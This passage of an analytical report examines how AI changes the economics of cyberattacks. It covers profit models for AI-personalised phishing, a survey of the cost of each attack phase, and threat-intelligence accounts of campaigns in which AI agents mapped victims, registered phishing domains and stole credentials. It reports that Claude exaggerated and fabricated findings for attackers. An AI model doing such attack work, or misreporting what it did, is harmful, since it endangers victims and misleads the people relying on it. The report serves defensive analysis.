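| Expected revenue per email | $1.73 | $1.72 |
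| Fixed cost per email | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| Time per target | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Revenue less fixed cost, per hour | $3.44 | $100.17 |
| Average US hourly wage | $34.55 | $34.55 |
| Profit per hour | −$31 | $66 |

Revenue per email is almost the same and the AI costs four cents more, so the whole gap in hourly profit comes from the time spent on each target. If the human expert also needed only one minute per target, he would earn about $69 an hour, slightly more than the automated attacker. If he spends 30 minutes on each target, he loses about $28 an hour even when every recipient clicks.

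However, the 30 minutes don't match the experiment, in which the expert wrote one email for the whole group. If that took half an hour in total for 24 recipients, the expert would earn about $48 an hour, not much less than the AI. Heiding and colleagues think a shared email wouldn't work on a larger and more varied group. That is plausible, but then there is no reason to expect the 54% click rate in such a group either.

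The minute counted for the automated attacker is also a rough guess, since the system ran without human help. Profit per hour rises without limit as the time approaches zero, so it isn't very useful for measuring a fully automated attack. Profit per recipient is easier to interpret. At American wages, the automated attacker makes about $1.09 per recipient and the human expert loses $15.55.

The attacker also has to build the tool, which Heiding and colleagues estimate takes 260 hours at $62 an hour, or $16,120. They calculate how many people he must target to earn this back, using an average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour. The last column repeats their calculation with the American wage.

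| Share of clicks that pay | Break-even at the Russian wage | Break-even at the US wage |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | 2,859 people | About 3,130 people |
| 2.35% | 10,213 people | About 14,740 people |
| 0.6% | 54,123 people | Never |

Harrow Pumps has 300 employees, so an attacker who built the tool for Harrow alone would lose most of his investment even in the best case. To recover it, he would have to use the tool on many companies. The estimated building cost is probably too high by now, because AI writes code much better than it did in 2024. If the tool cost $1,000 to build, he would break even at about 630 people in the middle case with the Russian wage.

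Heiding and colleagues also report that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable. This probably refers to Russian wages and the highest conversion rate, where the AI earns about $339 an hour and the human expert about $6. The ratio is large mainly because the expert's hourly profit is so small. Per recipient, excluding the cost of building the tool, the AI earns about $5.64 and the expert $3.08. AI is therefore much more valuable to an attacker with many potential targets and little time than to one with few targets, whose profit it would not quite double.

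### What the profit model leaves out

Heiding and colleagues assume that attackers observe nothing about individuals before choosing them, which removes target selection from the calculation. They also assume that the chance of success is unrelated to how much a victim would yield. In practice, one accountant who can approve payments may be worth more to an attacker than all the other employees combined.

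In an invented example, one person in 100 would yield $10,000 and the others about $36 each, so the average is still $136. An attacker spends four cents per person on AI to find the valuable one, then has a human expert spend 30 minutes on that person. With the same click and conversion rates, the expert now earns about $212 an hour, compared with a loss of $31 without selection. The email takes the expert as long as before, so the work becomes profitable only because the AI chose the recipient, which depends on whether it can really tell who the valuable people are.

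The conversion rate is the weakest number in the calculation. Heiding and colleagues say they found no credible estimate for phishing, and the industry averages they used instead cover actions such as buying food online, which is very different from giving a password to a criminal. They repeated the calculation with the lowest and highest averages, 0.6% for real estate and 7.9% for food and drink. At American wages, automated phishing loses $11 an hour at the low rate and earns $310 an hour at the high one.

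They also don't count the time needed to turn a click into money, and acknowledge that this makes their profit estimates too high. The omission matters much more for the AI than for the human, because AI has already made the early steps cheap and its profit depends on the human work that remains. At the middle conversion rate, about one email in 79 leads to a payoff. Suppose each payoff takes two hours of work, for example to get into an account and move the money. That adds about a minute and a half per recipient. The human expert still loses $31 an hour, but the automated attacker's profit falls from $66 to about $5.

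Heiding and colleagues note that large profits may last only until people and companies adapt. Assuming the middle conversion rate, automated phishing loses money below a click rate of about 20% at American wages and about 4% at Russian wages. AI-personalised emails got a click rate of 10.4% at TU Braunschweig, where employees had just been warned about phishing. At that rate, an attacker would lose money in the United States and make a small profit in Russia, before the cost of building the tool.

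### The cost of 13 past attacks

If researching a target takes few resources compared with the rest of an attack, reducing them won't change much. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main risk from advanced AI in hacking is that it could sharply reduce the time, money or skill needed for stages that used to take a lot of them. To find those stages, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 attacks since 2010, including the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme and the data breach at the credit agency Equifax.

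Each expert estimated the resources that a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat every phase of two attacks without AI. Two experts assessed each of seven attacks, one expert assessed each of the other six, and a round of feedback followed. The team converted working days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

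| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

(One attack, on the software company SolarWinds, accounts for most of the $525,000. Without it, the average for actions on objectives is $16,500.)

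The averages probably cover all 13 attacks, because the shares add up to about 100% and the average for exploitation is below the 10% cut-off for a bottleneck. However, one passage in the paper suggests that they cover only the attacks in which a phase was a bottleneck.

At the assumed salary, reconnaissance took about a month of skilled work. If AI made it free, an attack with these average shares would cost 19% less, so the same budget would cover 24% more attacks. Making weaponization free instead would allow 56% more, and making both free would more than double the number. These effects are substantial but much smaller than the hundredfold fall in the invented example.

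The survey supports the claim that much of the work comes before the break-in, though more of it goes into preparing malicious software than into studying the victim. It provides little information about target selection, because the experts started from a known victim and had no reason to count time spent on organisations that the attackers considered and rejected. It also has no separate figure for infrastructure. The estimates are hindsight judgements by one company's staff about attacks chosen for their exceptional impact, and the work in an ordinary ransom attack on Harrow might be divided very differently.

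### If the real limit comes later

Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* gives a reason to doubt that cheaper preparation leads to many more attacks. Something must be limiting the number of attacks, or attackers would already be carrying out more. The limit may be a step that gets steeply harder as attacks multiply, which the institute calls a rate-limiting step, or a reaction to the attacks, such as a police crackdown. AI will raise the number of attacks significantly only if it helps with every rate-limiting step, no strong reaction follows, and defenders don't benefit just as much.

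The institute applies this test to targeted phishing. It counts finding targets as a bottleneck, along with writing to victims, moving through a company's network, gaining higher privileges there and finding the valuable data. It doesn't count setting up infrastructure. It expects AI agents to remove the bottlenecks in scams that only need the victim to send money or a password, but thinks attacks through a company's network may need more advanced AI. These are judgements. The institute's scale of AI ability starts at GPT-4, a 2023 model, so its view of which steps are still too hard for AI is probably out of date, though the reasoning doesn't depend on that view.

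It also points out that the pool of viable victims is finite. AI can find them faster but can't create more of them, so attacks aimed at a few very valuable people may not increase much.

Herley thinks the hardest part for criminals is often getting the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore recruit money mules, who receive the stolen money, often without knowing where it came from, and send it on irreversibly. A mule can make one or two transfers before the banks step in. A thief with enough mules for 100 accounts gains nothing from a thousand more passwords. This would explain why criminals reportedly sell stolen bank logins for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts. Herley also cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only $2.7 million.

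His evidence is from 2012 and earlier, and the limit he describes doesn't apply equally to all crimes. Mules matter when a thief empties a bank account, but the group in the Harrow story demands a ransom, so the victim sends the money. The institute gives cryptocurrency payment as an example of a collection method that isn't a bottleneck. A ransom group still has to spend time negotiating, and the victim may refuse to pay.

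Choosing better victims can raise a thief's income even where mules are the limit. Suppose he can empty only 100 accounts a year. With an average of $2,000 in each, he makes $200,000. If AI helps him pick accounts with an average of $6,000, he makes $600,000 from the same number of thefts. The institute's test is whether the number of attacks will rise, and that number has not changed, though the victims have lost three times as much. The same reasoning applies if the limit is skilled hackers who can handle only 20 break-ins a year. The choice of victims matters more when the attacker has less capacity for the later steps.

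The argument that exploitation is the true limit is harder to judge from the Google survey. Exploitation was a bottleneck in only four of the 13 attacks, but an attacker usually has to write the exploit before using it, and the experts may have counted that work under weaponization. For a single elaborate attack, building the malicious software costs more than reconnaissance. But an attacker can often use the same software against many companies, while he has to research each company separately. At the survey's average costs, total spending on reconnaissance would overtake spending on weaponization at the fifth victim ($224,000 compared with $206,700), if the software needed no changes and each victim took as much research as the last.

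Defenders' reactions also depend on how attackers choose targets. Herley notes that attacks on millions of people are easy to notice, so they attract more defenders and rival criminals. A group that attacks 50 well-chosen companies draws less attention than one that earns the same income by attacking 5,000, so it may be able to continue for longer.

Herley suggests that defenders could make it harder to choose targets by planting phantom ones, such as fake bank accounts that waste an attacker's effort. If fakes outnumber real candidates nine to one and look just as promising, the share of viable targets falls to a tenth of what it was. An attacker who can research every candidate for a few cents might recognise crude fakes, so convincing ones would need consistent job histories, colleagues and staff pages, much like the invented people in a synthetic target population.

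## Reports of real attacks that used AI

Threat intelligence reports, which AI developers, cloud providers and security firms publish about attackers they have observed, are the best place to look for signs that attackers use low-effort research to reach more victims, or more valuable ones. For the pre-compromise phases, the important details are who or what chose the victims, who mapped their systems, and where the attackers' domains and servers came from. Most reports describe the mapping at length and the other two much more briefly.

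### Google's baseline

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) describes how attackers used Google's Gemini, and reports separately on groups backed by Iran, China, North Korea and Russia. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reports that groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini but had not found new techniques. SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025) lists their main uses as reconnaissance, vulnerability research and writing content.

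Data Privacy + Security Insider (2025) quotes one of the uses as "gathering information about potential targets", which is ambiguous. A group that asks about 50 defence companies may be deciding which one to attack, or studying all 50 because its government has already named them as targets.

*Google Discloses Gemini AI Abuse by APT Groups* (Morris) gives a more specific example from early 2026. A North Korean group used Gemini to turn public information into detailed profiles of people who work in defence and cybersecurity. Most hacking tests leave out this kind of research on individuals. The group had already chosen which professions to target, but Gemini may have helped it pick people within them.

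In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) announced that attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity gains, based on malware that changes its behaviour while running. For reconnaissance, however, the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was still reporting productivity gains in February 2026, with attackers doing familiar research faster.

### Campaigns in which people named the victims

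In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

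A person began each attack by entering a target. Claude, running in Anthropic's coding tool, then mapped the organisation's systems and looked for weaknesses with very little guidance. It worked on several victims at once and kept separate notes on each. People stepped in at a few points, for instance to approve moving from reconnaissance to breaking in. In Anthropic's example of one attack, going from the first scan to exploring the internal network took Claude one to four hours of work and the human operator two to ten minutes.

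Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of its requests. The estimate doesn't cover the decision to attack these 30 organisations, or how well Claude did its work. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, though Anthropic gives no error rate. For example, it claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved.

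Anthropic also does not explain who obtained the group's servers. Its section on "operational infrastructure" covers the software used with Claude, most of which was freely available.

A Russian espionage group automated more of the preparation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) calls it GTG-20006 and links it to more than 20 targeted organisations, mainly government bodies, embassies and defence companies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group used AI to identify the organisations' email and remote-access systems and to build lists of phishing targets from public sources. A person still made each decision about whom to attack.

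GTG-20006 is also the clearest reported case of AI obtaining attack infrastructure. The group's automated workflows looked for suitable domains, registered them and set up hosting for phishing emails. People mainly stepped in to improve the instructions, though presumably they also supplied the money and the identities. Anthropic could see that AI did this work because the group used Claude for it; registration records couldn't have revealed that. The case shows that AI can obtain infrastructure for a capable group, but Anthropic doesn't report how long the domains lasted or how often a registrar refused an order.

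The same group also broke into at least three companies that run guest WiFi for hotels, then combined guest records with data from guests' devices to focus on people connected with Ukraine. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person or an AI selected these targets.

Targeted campaigns no longer require a state's resources. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist, working alone, who used Claude to attack European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist chose targets for political reasons and got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets. AI made it possible for one person to attack that many organisations.

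### Campaigns that took whoever was exposed

In an opportunistic campaign, the attacker searches the internet for a particular weakness and attacks whoever has it, without choosing victims in advance.

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a campaign against FortiGate firewalls, which companies place between their network and the internet. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries. The owners had left the firewalls' login pages open to the internet and protected them with weak passwords, and AWS saw no use of software flaws. AWS rates the attacker's skills as low to medium, and reports that the attacker used AI to write attack plans and many of the tools, apparently including some for scanning.

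The attacker picked victims from the results of the scan. If Harrow Pumps had owned a FortiGate with a weak password, it could have been on the attacker's list before anybody knew that it made pumps. The attacker would have had no reason to ask whether Harrow could pay a ransom until it was on the list.

The attacker also selected targets by abandoning well-defended networks and moving on to easier ones. This takes almost no judgement about companies, but it makes sense only if each attempt is cheap, as in Herley's calculation of when it pays to attack everyone.

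The attacker ran one of the AI-written programs, which AWS calls a reconnaissance tool, only after getting into a victim's network, so its use belongs under Discovery in MITRE's scheme and is not evidence about what AI does before a break-in. The same is true of a case from TrendAI (2026), the business security arm of Trend Micro, in which an AI agent ran its own reconnaissance inside a target's network.

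The ShinyHunters collective is known for stealing data and demanding payment. According to Anthropic, a French-speaking operator in the collective found victims by downloading 1.8 million Android apps and searching them for access keys that developers had left in by mistake. Most of his confirmed breaches relied on these keys and others taken from a site where programmers share code. He used a standard scanning program for the search. AI helped more once the attackers were inside, because it could interpret systems that the operators often didn't understand.

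### Six hours from a victim's cloud

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of September 2026 describes a case in which AI agents did more of the work before the break-in. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* summarises it. In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems, probably for money. The attacker gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of instructions for agents. The resulting campaign took under six hours to plan, build and run, and captured thousands of third-party credentials. The agents managed scanning for vulnerable systems, fixed problems as they came up and switched between network addresses without human help.

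The attacker used the first victim's systems as infrastructure. Attack traffic left from that organisation's legitimate addresses, so to the next victims it seemed to come from an ordinary organisation. The attacker did not need to register a domain or build up a server's reputation. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) places the break-in at the first victim before the agents' work, so the six hours cover only the second half of the operation. Neither account explains why the attacker picked the first victim.

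Google also found a command server that its owner had left exposed. It hosted an automated system for reconnaissance and for managing stolen credentials. The open directory soon became a working dashboard that sorted and checked more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. That figure doesn't show how many secrets AI helped to steal, or how many victims there were, since one company can lose hundreds of secrets.

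Keys for AI services are a fairly new kind of attack infrastructure. An attacker who steals one gets computing power at the owner's expense, and the activity appears under the owner's account in the provider's records. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others, and the French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen keys. A test that gives the model a command server and an unlimited account leaves out the work of obtaining them.

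### Three exposed servers in October

TrendAI later analysed three servers that attackers had used against organisations in Japan and left exposed. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that AI's role was very different on each.

One attacker divided the work among 44 agents, which handled everything from reconnaissance through command and control to the final report. Over a short period in October 2026, the agents checked at least 19 organisations for usable weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, and wrote up each one in the same format. Being checked doesn't mean that an organisation was breached. The agents also produced fake login pages in Japanese. The concentration on Japan suggests that a person had limited the search, though it is unclear where the list of targets came from.

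On another server, TrendAI found traces of a 24-day operation in August and September. A person led it, and a language model helped plan it and write tools. One aim was to take over AI systems and use their computing capacity cheaply.

The remaining server belonged to an experienced operator who had run at least six opportunistic campaigns since January against exposed network devices and servers. The operator used AI only to develop tools and scripts. This operator had the most known campaigns but relied on AI the least, which shows that opportunistic attacks don't require AI agents. TrendAI concludes that attackers have a larger workforce but "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

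### How far the automation goes

| Campaign | Who or what chose the victims | Who mapped them | Where the infrastructure came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | People | Claude, with little guidance | Not reported |
| GTG-20006 | People, with AI-built phishing lists | AI workflows | AI registered domains and set up hosting |
| FortiGate devices | A scan for exposed login pages | The scan, then an AI-written tool inside the network | Servers of unreported origin |
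| ShinyHunters operator | Mostly keys left in apps and code | AI, largely after the break-in | Ten cloud machines and stolen AI access |
| Six-hour credential theft | A scan that AI agents ran | AI agents | The first victim's cloud systems |
| 44 agents | Unclear | AI agents | AI platform handled command and control |

The evidence for automating the whole sequence, including the choice of victims, is stronger for opportunistic campaigns than for targeted ones. In opportunistic campaigns, a company becomes a victim because a login page or a key was available. Software could check for that long before language models, so the automation doesn't show that AI has become good at choosing victims. In targeted campaigns, AI has taken over much of the mapping, but people still choose the victims. Anthropic writes that humans remain "heavily involved in target selection".

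A Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, came closest to letting AI choose its targets. Its operators, two of them undergraduates, gave an AI workflow some sectors of interest. The workflow found organisations in those sectors, mapped their exposed systems and used each round's results to add targets for the next. The group targeted about 50 organisations, and its operators apparently chose which ones to focus on. They concentrated their hands-on break-ins on companies in China.

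Another group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, using nearly the same method on each. The group hoped to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to access it failed. A person had already chosen the industry and the method, so each company required little further judgement.

None of these campaigns is a documented case of AI sorting through thousands of companies like Harrow to find the best victims. The best evidence of models picking their own victims still comes from incidents during evaluations. The lack of a documented case doesn't show that AI can't do this. Espionage groups probably get their priorities from a government, and typing in 30 names takes minutes, so automating that step would save them almost no time. Criminals with thousands of candidates would gain more, but they could sort a list in an ordinary chat that looks like market research.

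Google and Anthropic seem to disagree about how autonomous attacks have become, mostly because Google's claim is limited to "fully" autonomous ones. Google wrote in its September report that it "has not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines" in real attacks. In its six-hour case, the attacker had broken in first and written the instructions. The same month, Anthropic described operations that ran for hours or days with minimal human input, though people still chose targets, reviewed results and turned the stolen data into money. The 44-agent operation took place after Google's statement and came closer to full autonomy, but the attacker still had to set it up.

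Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, quotes an expert who also considers fully autonomous attacks an emerging capability. He expects attackers to keep using AI mainly to improve the existing stages of an attack. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, November 2026) describes campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents with standard tools to automate intrusions on several platforms.

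More autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of its most serious cases. It is concerned because more targets become worth attacking as campaigns get cheaper, which is the logic of Herley's threshold. The 600 FortiGate devices fit this argument, but an ordinary mass scan could also explain them. A proper test would compare the size and wealth of victims before and after attackers adopted AI, which none of these campaign reports attempts.

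### What each observer misses

An AI developer sees what attackers ask its model to do, but often not what happens next. If a criminal asks a chatbot for a profile of Harrow's accountant, the developer can't tell whether he ever wrote to her. The developer sees more when an agent carries out the attack, because the results of the agent's commands come back to the model. This is partly why Anthropic could confirm some of GTG-1002's break-ins, though it acknowledges that it saw only the group's use of Claude. No developer can see an attacker who runs a freely available model on his own machines. *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it’s doing the break-in*, Help Net Security's summary of a report by the security company Check Point, lists running such models among the ways attackers get AI.

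Incident responders, by contrast, can see what an attacker did to a victim, but only after somebody has discovered the breach and called them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of such investigations in 2025, but responders won't hear from a company that a group studied and decided not to attack. They may also be unable to tell whether a person or an AI prepared an attack. Dekel and Fakterman found that the agents in their campaigns left distinctive traces, which should help responders recognize attacks that agents carry out on a victim's systems.

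Passive research is difficult or impossible for the victim to detect. GTG-10007 ran 13 AI agents on a schedule to collect open-source material, including public pages of the US military, and a page's owner can't easily distinguish such a visitor from any other. Some research never touches the victim's systems. SecurityBrief US describes attackers who obtain people's locations and device details from online advertising auctions, without installing anything. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) explains that Google tries to get a broader view by combining Mandiant's investigations with records from Gemini and its own research. A group that uses another company's model for passive research and then drops the target can still be absent from all three sources.

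Servers that attackers leave exposed are unusually good evidence. On them, AWS and TrendAI found attackers' own plans, target lists and logs, which victims' records don't contain. These files can include organisations that the attacker failed to break into or never got round to attacking. But this evidence covers only attackers who leave their servers open, so it probably misses the most careful groups.

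The organisations that publish these reports also have products to sell. Check Point's summary ends with advice to defend "at machine speed", AWS's post recommends several AWS products, and Anthropic urges security teams to adopt AI for defence. These interests could influence which cases a company publishes and how it describes them, but they don't make the facts wrong. For example, AWS reports that the attacker it describes failed repeatedly at anything beyond the simplest attacks, and its main advice is to fix passwords and login pages. Anthropic's reports show its own product helping criminals, which is bad publicity, though they also make the product look powerful.

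Outsiders can check little of this. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic publishes claims nobody can verify and that the media repeat them uncritically. The complaint is reasonable, even from an anonymous post, because the account records are private. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, a catalogue entry on GTG-1002, follows Anthropic's account closely and does not appear to add an investigation of its own. Part of the GTG-20006 case has better support. Anthropic points out that Microsoft had published its own report on the hotel WiFi attacks two months earlier.

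### What a count can establish

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives the largest count in this group of reports. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and classifies what each one did by MITRE ATT&CK technique. Together, the accounts used AI for all 14 tactics in the version of ATT&CK current at the time, from reconnaissance to the final damage. The most common family of techniques was developing capabilities, which 574 accounts (69%) used. Only 54 (6.5%) used AI to move through a victim's network.

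Of those 574 accounts, 560 were used to develop malware. MITRE lists this under Resource Development, together with obtaining domains and servers, although it is a different kind of work. The count therefore supports the claim that the banned users often wanted help with malicious software, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears that AI matters most before a break-in.

The accounts aren't a random sample either. Guru and colleagues chose them from a larger number of banned accounts because they had enough detail to classify. That probably favours people who wrote malware or ran long sessions over people who asked a few questions about a company.

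Different detection rates can distort a comparison between phases. Suppose 1,000 accounts use a model to research victims and another 1,000 use it to write malware. The developer catches 5% of the researchers, whose questions look innocent, and 40% of the malware writers. Its count is 50 against 400, although the two uses are equally common. If it catches 10% of the researchers the following year, the count of AI-assisted reconnaissance doubles without any change in what attackers do. (These figures are invented.)

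Guru and colleagues scored 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. They say better detection may account for part of the rise.

A count of ATT&CK techniques also leaves out anything the framework has no category for. Guru and colleagues point out that it has no category for autonomous target selection. Even if a model had chosen the victims in all 832 cases, the count wouldn't show it. Nor does ATT&CK record the degree of autonomy. GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because Claude linked the steps together, which no ATT&CK technique covers.

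Even a complete count of attackers who use AI wouldn't measure how much it helps them. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that everyone in the field can now assume all attackers use AI in some capacity. If he is right, nearly all attackers who do reconnaissance will soon use AI for it. To find out whether AI makes them faster, more accurate or more successful, researchers would have to compare them with similar attackers who don't use it, and there may be few of those left.

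A count of AI-assisted reconnaissance can establish the minimum number of accounts or groups that tried it on the services investigators could see. If detection methods stay the same, a large change in the count is also a reason to look closer. A minimum is often enough for deciding what to test. Google DeepMind, for example, used its 12,000 recorded attempts to find out what attackers try. A single well-documented case can also be enough. GTG-20006 is a good reason to test whether a model can obtain domains and hosting, even if such cases turn out to be rare.
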